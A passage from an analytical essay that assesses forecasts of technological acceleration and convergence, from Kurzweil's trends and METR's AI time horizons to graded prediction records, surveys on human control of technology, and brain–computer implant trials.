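The overall trend is a series of S-curves, each steeper than the last. Kurzweil's best evidence is a plot of the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. By his figures, speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth computing paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing power to keep growing without it.

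When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he was choosing points to suit his curves, Kurzweil answered that adding more points made the trend clearer. He said nobody would find a calculator from 1901 that offered better value than a computer from 2001. This is a fair answer about the past, but the forecast depends on the fourth step. As the philosopher Karl Popper insisted, a trend is not a law, so four successful replacements don't guarantee a fifth.

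Kurzweil also forecasts "progress", which, unlike computing, has no unit and can't be checked against an instrument. He says that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, assuming that the rate doubles every decade. The arithmetic is correct. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate and each later decade at double the one before, the total is 20,460 years. His evidence for the doubling is the shrinking interval between paradigm shifts, which depends on which events someone chooses to count. He has charted such shifts back through biological evolution, and when the writer Kevin Drum extended the chart, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. If that chart can't be extended, the forecast has to rest on narrower measurements such as the 49 machines.

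Modis objects that a cascade of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which he calls the envelope, and that the envelope levels off too. Italy built its railways in three waves, and chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries. In both cases the waves together formed one S-curve. In his model, product cycles lengthen until the midpoint of the envelope and shorten afterwards, so a technology whose generations last only 30 per cent as long as they once did is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil, however, takes shorter intervals between breakthroughs as a sign of acceleration. The same shortening can therefore support a forecast of acceleration or of levelling off, depending on which curve the forecaster assumes.

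Modis also estimates how much growth is left. He argues that a process can't seriously affect society until it has completed at least 10 per cent of its growth, so anything that already affects it seriously can grow at most about tenfold more. He bases this on the vulnerability of young trees and on examples such as oil and world population. The rule is doubtful because applying it requires knowing the ceiling it is supposed to estimate. His population curves show how uncertain ceilings are. An S-curve fitted to data from 1900–2009 flattens this century, while one fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000 rises towards 1.75 trillion people by 2700. Modis admits that the 1.75 trillion figure is very uncertain. His 33 per cent ceiling for internet use outside the West proved much too low.

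According to Modis, Kurzweil answers this type of objection by saying that exponential growth will end, but only after the singularity, when it no longer matters. The logic is sound, but Kurzweil is in effect claiming that the ceiling on growth is very high, while Modis is claiming that it is low. Neither of them can determine its height from the early part of the curve.

### What extending a trend assumes about research

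A technology can improve at a steady rate while needing more and more researchers to sustain it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers who produce that growth, and call the result research productivity. It has fallen steeply for computer chips, where doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly twenty times over that period, so each doubling took, on average, about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

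Kurzweil's third step allows for growing resources, so these findings don't contradict the history he describes. But a forecaster who extends Moore's law also assumes that firms will keep enlarging their research staff, and the supply of people is limited. Machines might do the research instead, so the forecast depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development.

A small model shows what would have to be true. Let A be the level of a technology and S the research effort:

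growth rate of A = S × A^(−β)

The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and Bloom and colleagues' results imply that it is above zero. If machines do the research, effort rises with the technology, say as A^φ. There are then three possibilities:

- If φ equals β, growth stays exponential.
- If φ is larger, growth becomes hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.
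- If φ is smaller, percentage growth declines even though machines are doing the research.

Exponential growth is easy to confuse with hyperbolic growth. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that the exponential function 2^t is finite at every date, whereas the hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth. Evidence that machines help with research is not enough to show a runaway, because they would have to keep helping by more than the problems get harder.

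Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that they will. He argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve the method by which one learned it, and he noted that people had designed every improvement to deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. That was an observation about the systems of 2016, and it can't settle what later ones do. His argument about diminishing returns has lasted better, because it doesn't depend on any particular system. The share of research that machines do is a poor guide here. If they did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go at most five times faster. (Walsh is not sceptical about AI in general. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, built largely by human effort.)

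He also observes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence, unlike computing power, has no natural unit. The two can also grow at very different speeds. If each extra step in a problem doubles the computing it requires, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more steps. The historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation more than a century ago. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he extended the doubling of coal extraction to thought itself and expected a "straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

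Even a well-measured trend becomes less certain with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. On average the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, but each year also brings a random shock that later years don't undo. In the simplest version, a forecaster who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead faces an error whose variance is proportional to

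τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. With twenty years of data, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is two and a half times as large for a forecast twenty years ahead as for one five years ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version of the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what followed. The errors grew broadly in line with the model's predictions.

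This is the best defence of extrapolation, because it gives a forecast with a realistic margin of error. It works for the cost of things people already make, such as solar panels, but it can't predict the date of an invention that doesn't exist yet, because there is no cost history to extend.

### The newest AI series

Nobody had a good measure of AI ability when Moravec and Kurzweil made their forecasts, so they used hardware as a substitute. Direct measures now exist. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about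 every seven months over 2019–2025.

By the spring of 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is almost exactly seven doublings from 16. Those doublings would take 1.7 years at 89 days each, or nearly four years at 207 days each, which is close to the older pace.

The calculation has a weak starting point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so all seven doublings lie beyond what METR can yet measure reliably. The choice of pace matters more than small errors in the starting point. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. A change of that size would move the date by about a month at the faster pace, while switching to the slower pace moves it by more than two years. A model with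 a 50 per cent horizon of one work-year would still fail half of such tasks.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models that took different tests can be compared. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Its data to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Recent progress is roughly a straight line on this index but exponential on METR's measure, although both cover AI models from the same period. The difference comes from the scales, as Walsh's point would suggest, and not from a mistake by either organisation. The index is useful for spotting a change of pace, but a forecaster who extends the trend by another 50 points can't tell from the score alone what a model at that level could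 do.

Both series are much better evidence about AI than transistor counts are. They support the claim that the trends have continued so far and, more loosely, that machines can replace human capacities, but neither measures whether people can overrule a machine.

### The slowest trend

Other technologies in the convergence forecasts have improved at very different speeds. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, so the cost halved about every 14 months on average. The fall was uneven. After laboratories switched to a new type of machine around January 2008, the cost dropped from about $3 million to less than $10,000 in four years. The switch is a good example of the paradigm shifts that Kurzweil describes.

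Robots have spread more slowly. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, a little more than double the number ten years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics's *World Robotics* (2025). Brain recording also advanced far more slowly than sequencing. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. These figures are a price, a count of installations and a laboratory record, so their doubling times are only roughly comparable. The number of robots installed, in particular, doesn't measure what a robot can do.

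A product that needs several technologies is ready only when the last of them is. A forecast of merger might require a live recording of all the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Going from 500 neurons to 86 billion takes about 27 doublings, or roughly 190 years at Stevenson and Kording's pace. Faster AI chips would not shorten that time unless they also improved the recording. Such a forecast therefore depends on a new recording method rather than an extension of the existing trend.

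Uncertain dates make the delay longer. If three technologies each have an even chance of being ready by 2040, independently of one another, the chance that all three will be ready by then is one in eight. A forecaster who takes the middle estimate for each field and predicts that the combination will be ready by 2040 is far too optimistic.

The usual reply is that the fields are not independent, because AI will speed up the slow ones. That may well happen, and it would be weak convergence. But it is an additional prediction, which anyone can test by checking whether the slow curve bends upward.

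Forecasters can also easily put the wrong technology on the list. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 because it needs software as well as hardware. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the necessary brain science would come too slowly. He was right that bottlenecks matter, but brain science has not been one for the models in METR's series, which have advanced by something closer to building from scratch.

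### Measuring convergence itself

Separate growth curves are evidence of weak convergence at most, so a convergence forecast also needs a measure of how the technologies are combining. Evan Michelson proposed five such measures in a chapter of Bainbridge and Roco's book: government spending, university programmes, alliances between firms, firms' expansion into new fields, and patents.

His figures did show activity in nanotechnology. The US government's 2005 budget request for the field was close to $1 billion, double the 2001 level, and the National Cancer Institute had committed $144.3 million over five years to using nanotechnology against cancer. Cornell University had founded a centre for nanobiotechnology with more than 40 academic staff. Sixty-three per cent of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index were funding nanotechnology research.

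Most of these trends measure effort. A government can double its spending on joint research without producing anything that works, and a food company that hires nanotechnologists has not yet combined two technologies. Funding may also reflect fashion, since researchers have a reason to describe their work as convergent once funders favour the word. Some of Michelson's examples are actual products, such as a chip under the skin that gives a hospital access to the patient's medical history. These are better evidence of strong convergence, but he presents them as individual cases and doesn't count how many there are.

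Patents come closer to measuring results. Of 6,400 nanotechnology patents that Roco identified for 2002, about 1,200 concerned molecular biology and microbiology and 800 concerned drugs and similar preparations, together about 31 per cent. This shows a large overlap between nanotechnology and biotechnology in one year. The share would show convergence only if it rose over time by more than the growth of biotechnology patents alone would produce. Michelson also reports that patents mentioning the atomic force microscope, an instrument for imaging surfaces at the nanoscale, rose from 100 in 1994 to more than 600 in 2003. He concedes that this shows the influence of nanotechnology and not convergence as such.

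He acknowledges other weaknesses. Years can pass between a discovery, its patent and the first citation. Until October 2004 the US patent office had no category for nanotechnology, so researchers had to search for the patents by keyword. The category made counting easier, but later counts are hard to compare with earlier ones because a rise might reflect only better labelling.

A stronger test would use the technical classes that patent offices assign to inventions. Researchers could count the patents assigned to two distant classes and compare that count with the number expected by chance, given the size of each class. This would still measure only patented combinations, and many patents never become products.

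Nearly all of Michelson's examples combine nanotechnology, biology and computing. The forecasts of merger depend on links between brain science and these other fields. Michelson notes that those links had received less attention, and he asks for case studies of them.

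## How earlier forecasts of convergence turned out

Many convergence forecasts gave dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The forecasters did fairly well on computing and badly on the human body. But nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed are about what machines can do rather than who controls them.

### The dates that convergence researchers gave

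In an appendix to the volume he edited with Roco, Bainbridge reported a survey of 26 contributors to the early NBIC reports. He listed 76 applications of converging technologies and asked when each would be achieved and how beneficial it would be, from 0 to 10. The lowest benefit rating, 4.5, went to weapons that soldiers control by thought, and the highest, 9.2, to the means of ensuring enough food, clean air and clean water. For each application he reported the median year, which a few extreme answers such as "never" can't distort. He didn't expect the dates to be accurate, and offered them as a professional judgement of how far away each goal was.

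For 41 of the 76 applications, the median year was 2025 or earlier. The table sorts these by how they stood in 2026. "Arrived" means most of what the contributors described is in regular use. "Partly arrived" means some of it is in regular use, or only some people have it. A forecast is "too vague" if no observation would clearly count against it. Another grader would probably classify several applications differently.

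| Verdict | Applications, by median year |
|---|---|
| Arrived (8) | **2010:** realistic simulations for military training. **2020:** cooperation across barriers of language and distance; research methods borrowed from other sciences; efficient tools for extracting information from DNA and proteins; substitutes for a missing sense; small, affordable sensors for watching inaccessible places; systems that adapt to human behaviour. **2025:** a portable AI adviser. |
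| Partly arrived (14) | **2015:** instant access to information anywhere; wearable health and environment sensors; smart clothing and accessories; free information that improves the lives of disadvantaged people. **2020:** a package of military technologies; greater creative abilities for artists and designers; factories that combine mass production with custom design; sensor networks on farms; combat aircraft that fly themselves; biologically inspired industrial design; networks that configure and protect themselves. **2025:** robots and software agents compatible with human goals; technologies that eliminate some disabilities; a science of services. |
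| Not arrived (7) | **2015:** internet access as quick for disabled people as for everyone else; soldiers with modified biochemistry. **2020:** personal sensors that identify what things are made of; error-free warning of chemical and biological attacks. **2025:** a more durable human body; brain monitoring in education; a deep understanding of visual language. |
| Too vague (12) | **2010:** better information for soldiers. **2015:** more effective administrators; new design methods for individuals. **2020:** faster learning; greater awareness of the forces that shape one's life; new categories of materials; stronger national security. **2025:** better relationships through "sociable technology"; a transformed legal system; better health, more unified science and reshaped business, all through convergence in general. |

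The most accurate forecasts were quite specific. The contributors expected genetic research to borrow principles from natural language processing by 2020, and biologists now train language models, which were developed for text, on DNA and protein sequences. This is a case of strong convergence, though on a small scale. The contributors also expected many people to have an AI adviser by 2025 that would help them understand their feelings and options. Chatbots on phones come close, although it is debatable whether they understand anyone's emotions. These chatbots draw little on nanotechnology or biology, so they are better evidence of progress in AI than of convergence.

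Five of the seven failures involve either the human body and brain or the detection of chemical and biological substances, which fits the slower trends in the previous section. But the contributors were sometimes too cautious about biology. Their median forecast for affordable sequencing of each person's genome was 2035, and affordable sequencing arrived more than a decade earlier. People still do not "fully understand genetic variations in human performance", though, which was part of the same forecast.

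With compound forecasts like this one, the hit rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. It is 20 per cent if only full successes count among all 41 applications, but 76 per cent if the vague ones are set aside and partial successes count. The military package, for instance, includes uncrewed combat vehicles, which exist, and "invulnerable data networks", which don't. The forecast of soldiers with modified biochemistry fails on a strict reading, but on a loose one it was already true in 2005, because US pilots took stimulants to stay awake on long missions.

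The last date in the survey is 2085, the contributors' median estimate for when people would have the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". They rated the benefit at 5.6. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of them seem to have worked in AI. But they knew the converging fields and mostly welcomed them, and still expected brain-equivalent machines more than half a century later than Kurzweil did. Evidently, people could believe in convergence without expecting machines to rule in the near future.

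The contributors also expected surgical nanorobots and a complete map of the brain's connections 35 years before a machine could match a whole brain, which they forecast for 2085. AI has since learned to write software and prove theorems without the nanorobots or the map. This suggests that the contributors misjudged which advances AI would need first, but it doesn't refute the 2085 date, since a machine with those abilities could still fall short of a whole brain.

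### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has one chapter of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019, so he is one of the few convergence forecasters whose record can be checked in detail. He has also graded his own predictions twice. According to the science journalist John Rennie's article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil said in early 2010 that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009. He counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He called only one "just wrong" and said he had meant it as a joke.

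Kurzweil's longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, covers 147 predictions for the same year. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, which gives the 86 per cent he was still citing to Fortune (2017) seven years later. He named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. Others have repeated the figure. The programmer Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, calling the accuracy rate "stunning".

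Independent graders rated the predictions much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a separate website, also rated them. In 2020, a group of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

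| Grader | Target year | Predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

Part of the gap arises because different people divided the same chapter into 108, 147 or 172 predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence is half right if it counts as two predictions, but a grader who treated it as one would probably mark it false, because the second half only says that local roads won't change.

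Another part of the disagreement is over what ordinary words like "common" mean. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009 and later insisted that they were. Rennie replied that they were a niche product, citing a market survey that projected they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015. Kurzweil also predicted eyeglasses with displays that project images into the eye. He counted this prediction as correct because some existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common.

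In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that people would use small devices instead of desktop machines, it was close to true when he said it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Graders who accept a loose reading of a forecast should also check whether that reading was already true when the forecast was made.

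The volunteers may also have made mistakes, since some may not have known about products that existed, and a hostile grader can always find a reading on which a forecast fails. Armstrong still thought Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, because even 30 per cent is well above chance for claims this specific. That is plausible, but nobody knows the chance rate. It would be better to compare Kurzweil's forecasts with other people's answers to the same questions in 1999, but nobody collected any.

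Kurzweil's worst failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality. All the graders agreed that five of his statements were false, including one about phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and one about a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which required no new technology. His predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019 but briefly came true in 2020 because of the pandemic, so someone who graded them a year later would have wrongly credited his theory of technology.

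Other futurists also seem to score highly when they grade their own forecasts. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist's blog post, describes a review of his team's 1990s forecasts for 2025. He rated 66 per cent correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct. The total of 88 per cent is very close to Kurzweil's.

Forecasters can make grading much easier by committing to dates in advance. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list in which each event has a "by" date, a "no earlier than" date, or both. He marked some events as not in his lifetime, which he defined as after 2049. In *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) colours each entry once the outcome is known. He still grades himself, but he has much less room to reinterpret a forecast afterwards. A sceptic who gives a "no earlier than" date can also be proved wrong, unlike one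 who only warns against hype in general.

### Forecasts by many people

A single author's record may reflect luck or an unusual style. Larger retrospective studies avoid this by collecting forecasts from many sources and grading them by the same rules. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but often not on time.

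Most convergence forecasts are expert judgements about events decades away. If the second result holds for them, their claims about what will exist deserve more trust than their dates. Fye and colleagues also found that forecast dates were too late about as often as too early, which counts against the common assumption that technology forecasters are always too optimistic.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, studied predictions from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. Expert assessors judged them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about acquiring and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. Bainbridge's contributors similarly did well at predicting advances in communication but badly at predicting changes to the human body. A forecast that machines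 will replace human thinking therefore has a better record behind it than a forecast that people will merge with machines.

These studies also have a selection problem. Researchers can grade only specific forecasts, and people who write those may know more about their subject or choose easier questions. Forecasters who wrote about the end of the human era rarely made predictions that could be graded, so their work is mostly missing from the sample. A high hit rate among the other forecasts therefore doesn't show that theirs are reliable.

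### Too fast and too slow

As Fisher and Severini describe, Henry Adams began extrapolating from coal to human thought with a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. By 1909 he had set 2025 as the latest date for his forecast, and that date has now arrived.

Adams calculated the date in his essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* by supposing that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the next two would last about 17 and 4 years, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 and about 4.5 years, and the limit would come around 2025.

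The formula is worthless, because a square root depends on the unit. The square root of 300 gives about 17 years, but the same period is 3,600 months, whose square root gives 60 months, or 5 years. His coal trend, by contrast, was a measurement. He reckoned that world output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. From 1900 to 2025 it actually grew roughly elevenfold. Had it kept doubling at the earlier rate, it would have grown almost 6,000-fold, to well over four trillion tonnes a year, several times all the coal in the world's proven reserves.

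Adams's date was probably close to the rapid improvement of AI by 2025 only by coincidence. He gave no mechanism that leads to AI, and a made-up formula with two possible end dates will occasionally land near something important by chance.

Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, made the opposite mistake and predicted too little growth. He fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and put the ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but the share later reached about 92 per cent. His error shows that forecasters who are sceptical about growth can also be wrong.

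The most important recent errors have also come from underestimating the pace of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. It asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the experts gave this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

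One surprise doesn't prove that forecasters are biased, since events with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about one time in twelve, but this one was part of a pattern. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is strong because the forecasters gave numbers beforehand and somebody else set the threshold. It supports the first of the four steps, at least for AI. It is weaker evidence for the third, because a system can win a mathematics medal without being able to do a mathematician's job.

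Forecasters can also expect AI to advance faster than it does. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then AI research itself, and build superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the first part of the scenario with events. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

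At that pace, the 33 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and the superintelligent systems would arrive in mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the ratio of actual to forecast progress stays constant, but in the scenario AI accelerates its own development, so a small early delay could grow or disappear. The forecasters again graded themselves, but they used numbers they had already published and reported a shortfall. *AI 2027* was close compared with many forecasts from 2022. However, its score covers only 2025, when the AI systems in the scenario are still under human control.

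### Whether anyone has tested a forecast about control

One survey did ask about control and set a date. Anderson and Rainie (2006), in *The Future of the Internet II*, put seven scenarios for 2020 to 742 people, many of them internet pioneers, and asked whether they agreed. Respondents could pass the invitation on to colleagues, so the sample was not random and has no margin of error. The third scenario, headed "Autonomous technology is a problem", combined several claims about 2020:

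1. Automated systems will "cut direct human input so completely out" of certain activities, surveillance and security among them, that the next two claims follow.
2. "Technology beyond our control will generate dangers and dependencies".
3. Those dangers "will not be recognized until it is impossible to reverse them".
4. The world will be on a "J-curve" of accelerating change.

Forty-two per cent agreed, 54 per cent disagreed and 4 per cent gave no answer. Anderson and Rainie wrote in summary that most respondents expected people to remain in charge. In the news report *Internet Visionaries*, Rainie called the result "a very split verdict". The answers can't really show which description is better, because a person who accepted every claim except the third had to agree or disagree with all of them together.

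Many did object to the third claim. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II*, Fred Baker, chairman of the Internet Society, argued that a computer is never completely out of control while somebody can pull its plug. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson thought people could reverse any technical change as long as they kept command of the police and other armed forces, though he added that the reversal might take the form of a social and economic collapse. This is a large concession, because people are unlikely to undo a change if they can do so only by wrecking their society, as Kaczynski argued.

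Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, gave the much more ordinary example of an airline agent telling her that "the computer won't allow it". She said people chose to program the computer that way, so they have control but have given it up. Her example fits both answers, and she said she could also have agreed with the scenario.

Observation alone could not have settled the matter in 2020. In the scenario, people don't notice the dangers until it is too late, so both sides expected that no danger would have been recognised yet. Only attempts to withdraw a technology would have been informative. In 2019, for example, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition. This shows that people could still withdraw one kind of surveillance in one city, but not that they could have withdrawn the others.

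More concrete forecasts about surveillance were easy to test, and at least one was completely wrong. Michael Dahan, a professor at Sapir Academic College in Israel, predicted in the same survey that every newborn in the industrialised countries would receive an implanted chip before 2020.

Bainbridge's list includes one forecast about which decision people would keep. By 2020, combat aircraft would launch, find targets, evade threats and return on their own, "requiring commands from humans only to fire weapons". The forecast about flying has partly come true. The forecast that people would always give the order to fire is less certain. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, although it didn't establish that any of them had killed someone that way. A confirmed case would refute that part of the forecast, but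 it would not amount to machine control over humanity.

To make a testable forecast of machine control, a forecaster would have to name a decision, who will try to take it back, and a date. One could predict that by 2035 some national regulator will order an AI system removed from a power grid, and that the operators will still be unable to comply a year later. But people rarely try to withdraw a system that works well, so control could be lost without anyone finding out. A company or ministry could check whether it can still manage without its AI systems by running without them for a week, and a series of such drills would produce a trend that forecasters could extend or dispute.

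People have kept control so far, but this is weak evidence against the main forecasts because most of them are conditional. Moravec, Vinge and Kaczynski predicted what would follow once machines matched or surpassed people at nearly everything, and machines had not done so in 2006 or 2020. Vinge gave the closest date, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. He said only that the human era would end shortly after that intelligence arrived.

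## Experiments in replacing the human body and brain

Forecasters have done worst on the human body and brain, and forecasts of merger and succession depend on both. These forecasts make some or all of four assumptions:

1. Engineers can copy what a body part does without copying its biological material.
2. Replacing enough parts amounts to replacing the whole.
3. The person survives the replacement.
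4. Machine bodies can do what human bodies do.

No experiment could settle whether the person survives, but laboratories have tested the other assumptions, at least in part.

### What brain implants can do

A brain–computer interface detects brain activity, and software translates it into commands for a machine. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, counted only 67 people in trials of implanted versions between 1998 and 2023. By May 2026 the number was still in the hundreds, according to Swetlitz, Rai and Tong, in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*.

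*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a man whom the nerve disease ALS has left paralysed and almost unable to speak clearly used a brain implant for nearly two years. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids, with 256 electrodes in total, in the area of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into likely sentences. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven before the implant, when he communicated through expert interpreters or with a head-controlled mouse.

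The system's accuracy depended on the task. When he read sentences from a screen, making sounds, it got more than 99 per cent of the words right at about 31 words a minute. In his own conversation, which was faster and mostly silent, it got 53 per cent of sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly right, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. He counted even "cat" for "cats" as an error.

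The man could also use the implant to select items on a screen by imagining hand movements. He was more than three times as fast this way as with an eye tracker when the targets were small, but the eye tracker was faster when they were large. The system needs wires through the skull, a cart of computers and about 20 minutes of setup by his carers each day.

Other trials have had similar successes, with different drawbacks:

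- **Typing.** Two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers, as Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes. The faster of them reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The researchers had to recalibrate the system before each use.
- **Grasping.** In March 2026 China approved an implant that controls an air-powered glove, which ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) calls the first approval of its kind in the world. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* puts the number of trial operations at 36 and says that every patient's grasp improved to some degree. A patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant by July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).
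- **Controlling a computer.** Elon Musk's company Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's claim that some of them typed at up to 40 words a minute. Seven people have joined its British trial, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

By November 2026, Neuralink claimed more than 30 participants and had announced permission for a pivotal trial, the stage that can supply evidence for approval. The device is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink's competitor Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Surgeons in Michigan have put in the first implant of its clinical trial, according to Fromson in *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*.

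Implants can also fail inside the body. Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025) reports that some of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled back from his brain tissue, which made the device less sensitive. Neuralink says that it changed its methods and that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people, but these are the company's own figures. The BrainGate research consortium has a longer safety record. Massachusetts General Hospital lists 68 harmful events related to the BrainGate device, six of them serious, though none required removing an implant.

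Speech decoders have become much faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that earlier decoders reached 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with 160 in natural conversation. The faster one got a quarter of its words wrong. The man in Card and colleagues' trial communicated more slowly than either, but he used his system in his working life, not just in tests.

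According to Vance, in *The Merge*, Musk thinks people and machines will become one. These trials give that forecast limited support, because the implants transmit a person's intentions to a machine but do not help form them. The speech system comes closest to doing so, since a language model chooses among candidate sentences and so supplies some of the wording. The man changed about one word in eight in the sentences he corrected, which he could do because he already knew what he meant to say. If an implant helped form the thought itself, its wearer would have nothing independent to check the result against.

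### From one part to the whole

The cochlear implant is better evidence that a machine can do a body part's job. It turns sound into signals for the auditory nerve, which a damaged inner ear can no longer do, and people have used such devices since the 1960s. A more recent example involves touch. *New Tech Offers Glimpse Into Future of BCIs* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2025) describes a man who controls a robotic arm through an implant and feels what its hand touches as if the hand were his own. In 2004 the Lund researchers were still only planning this kind of feedback. Such an arm is a working example of strong convergence on a small scale.

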